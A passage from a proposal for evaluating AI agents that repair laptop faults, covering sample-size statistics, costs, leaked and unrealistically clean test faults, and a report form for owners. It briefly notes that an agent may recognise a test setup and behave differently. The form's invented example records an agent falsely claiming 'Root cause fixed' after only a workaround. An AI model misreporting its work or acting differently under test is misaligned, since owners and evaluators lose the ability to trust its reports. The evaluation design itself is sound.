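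Running each of the 24 faults five times gives 120 runs, but these contain less information than 120 different faults would. If an agent repairs a missing keyboard shortcut once, it will probably do so again, so the later runs add little about how it handles other faults. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, between runs of the same fault. It is 0 if one result does not help to predict the next, and 1 if all runs of a fault always end the same way. With *m* runs per fault, the effective number of runs is

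total runs ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ).

For five runs and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 120 runs count as 40 independent runs. At a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ *n*), which is 9 points when *n* is 120 but about 15 points when *n* is 40. An observed rate of 50% would be compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 65%.

The assumed correlation of 0.5 is reasonable, because Claude Opus 5's results on Li and colleagues' business tasks imply a correlation of at least about 0.4.

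Evaluators who can do more runs should add faults rather than repeats. Doubling the runs from five to ten for each of the same 24 faults would reduce the margin of error only from 15.5 to 14.8 points. Testing 48 faults five times each would take the same number of runs and reduce it to 11 points. Some repeats are still necessary to measure consistency.

### Cost, leaked faults and clean faults

The most obvious objection is that the tests take time and money. Five runs of 36 cases make 180 runs. If each run takes an hour of agent work and another hour to restore the laptop and repeat the boots, four laptops need 90 hours, and an assistant has to be present for about half of that time. Model charges are probably modest. Runs with the most capable models cost $0.98 on the radio bench. Tseng and colleagues paid about $165 to run three agents through 200 tickets once, or 28 cents per run. A long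 repair would cost more, but even at $10 per run the total would be $1,800.

Comparisons with people cost much more. With a two-hour limit, they could take 144 hours of ordinary users' time and 72 hours of technicians' time. However, evaluators need to run them only once for each set of faults and can reuse the results for every agent they test on that set.

Virtual hardware could reduce the cost further. *EmbedGym* (2026) lets coding agents load firmware onto simulated devices, press simulated buttons and change sensor readings. People approve the hardware description at the start and check the reference firmware on physical boards at the end. A repair test could use virtual machines in a similar way for the eight faults in settings and services. Using them for many more faults would be unwise. In *Making bare-metal testing accessible to every developer*, Roukala (2021) argues for testing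 drivers on physical machines because users run them on real hardware, and the same reason applies to repairs.

Leaks are harder to deal with, since an agent may remember a public fault from training or look up the answer during the run. Evaluators should allow it to look up answers and log the pages it visits, because an owner would be glad of the help, even though many tests would count it as cheating. They can use the private faults to measure how well the agent does without a published answer.

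This comparison can detect only large effects. With 12 faults in each group, five runs of each fault and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same fault, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. If an agent repaired 70% of the public faults and 50% of the private ones, the gap could easily be due to chance. Testing also reveals the private faults to the company that runs the model, because it receives the complaint, the commands and their output. The evaluators therefore need either a promise that the company will not train on them or a new set of faults for every round.

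The most serious objection is probably that planted faults are too clean. They sit on a fresh installation with nothing else wrong, while an owner's laptop has years of old software, unrelated errors in the log and the remains of earlier repair attempts. The agent may also recognise a spotless laptop as a test and behave differently. Zhang studied real sessions partly to avoid this problem.

Starting from reported faults helps make tests realistic. Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2026) built *AIFaultBench* from 770 real bugs in AI software, with evidence of how to reproduce them, partly because of doubts about how realistic existing benchmarks are. For laptops, evaluators can also plant the reported faults on copies of disks that volunteers have used for years, after replacing the private files. They can also include the failed repairs that the person who reported the fault had already tried.

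A few cases could use naturally occurring faults instead of planted ones. Dealers in used electronics sell broken laptops cheaply, and some of these laptops have faults that nobody has diagnosed. The evaluators would give such a laptop to the agent first and then have technicians find the cause by swapping parts. These cases should not count toward the main score, because every laptop would be different and some causes would remain unknown. If an agent does well on the planted faults and badly on the broken laptops, the planted faults were too easy.

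### A form for owners

An owner with one laptop and one fault can't run this test, but can record most of what it measures using the proposed form below. The entry on other attempts takes a minute to fill in and helps readers judge whether the result is typical or lucky. The right-hand column gives example entries for an invented laptop that loses Wi-Fi after sleep.

| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
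| Machine, and versions of system, driver and BIOS before and after | Model and version numbers; nothing changed during the repair |
| Agent, model and permissions | Product and model name; approval for each command |
| First message, word for word | "Wi-Fi is gone when I open the lid" |
| How often the fault appeared before | 10 of 10 sleeps |
| Cause, according to the agent | Wi-Fi card does not return from its lowest power state |
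| Evidence for that cause | Undid the change and the fault came back; restored it and the fault went away |
| Changes still on the machine | One configuration file |
| Root-cause repair or workaround | Workaround |
| How often the fault appeared afterwards, and date of last check | 0 of 20 sleeps; checked again three weeks later |
| Anything else broken or worse | Files, sound and monitor fine; battery drains slightly faster in sleep |
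| Physical help | Two restarts; phone connected for internet access |
| Information given | Told it that the Wi-Fi icon was missing |
| Judgement given | Told it once to keep looking |
| Time and cost | 70 minutes, 25 of them the owner's; monthly subscription |
| Agent's closing claim, and whether it was true | "Root cause fixed"; false, because the BIOS defect remains |
| Other attempts with agents, including failures | Four other faults: two repaired, two not |
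| Session log | Published, with passwords and serial numbers removed |
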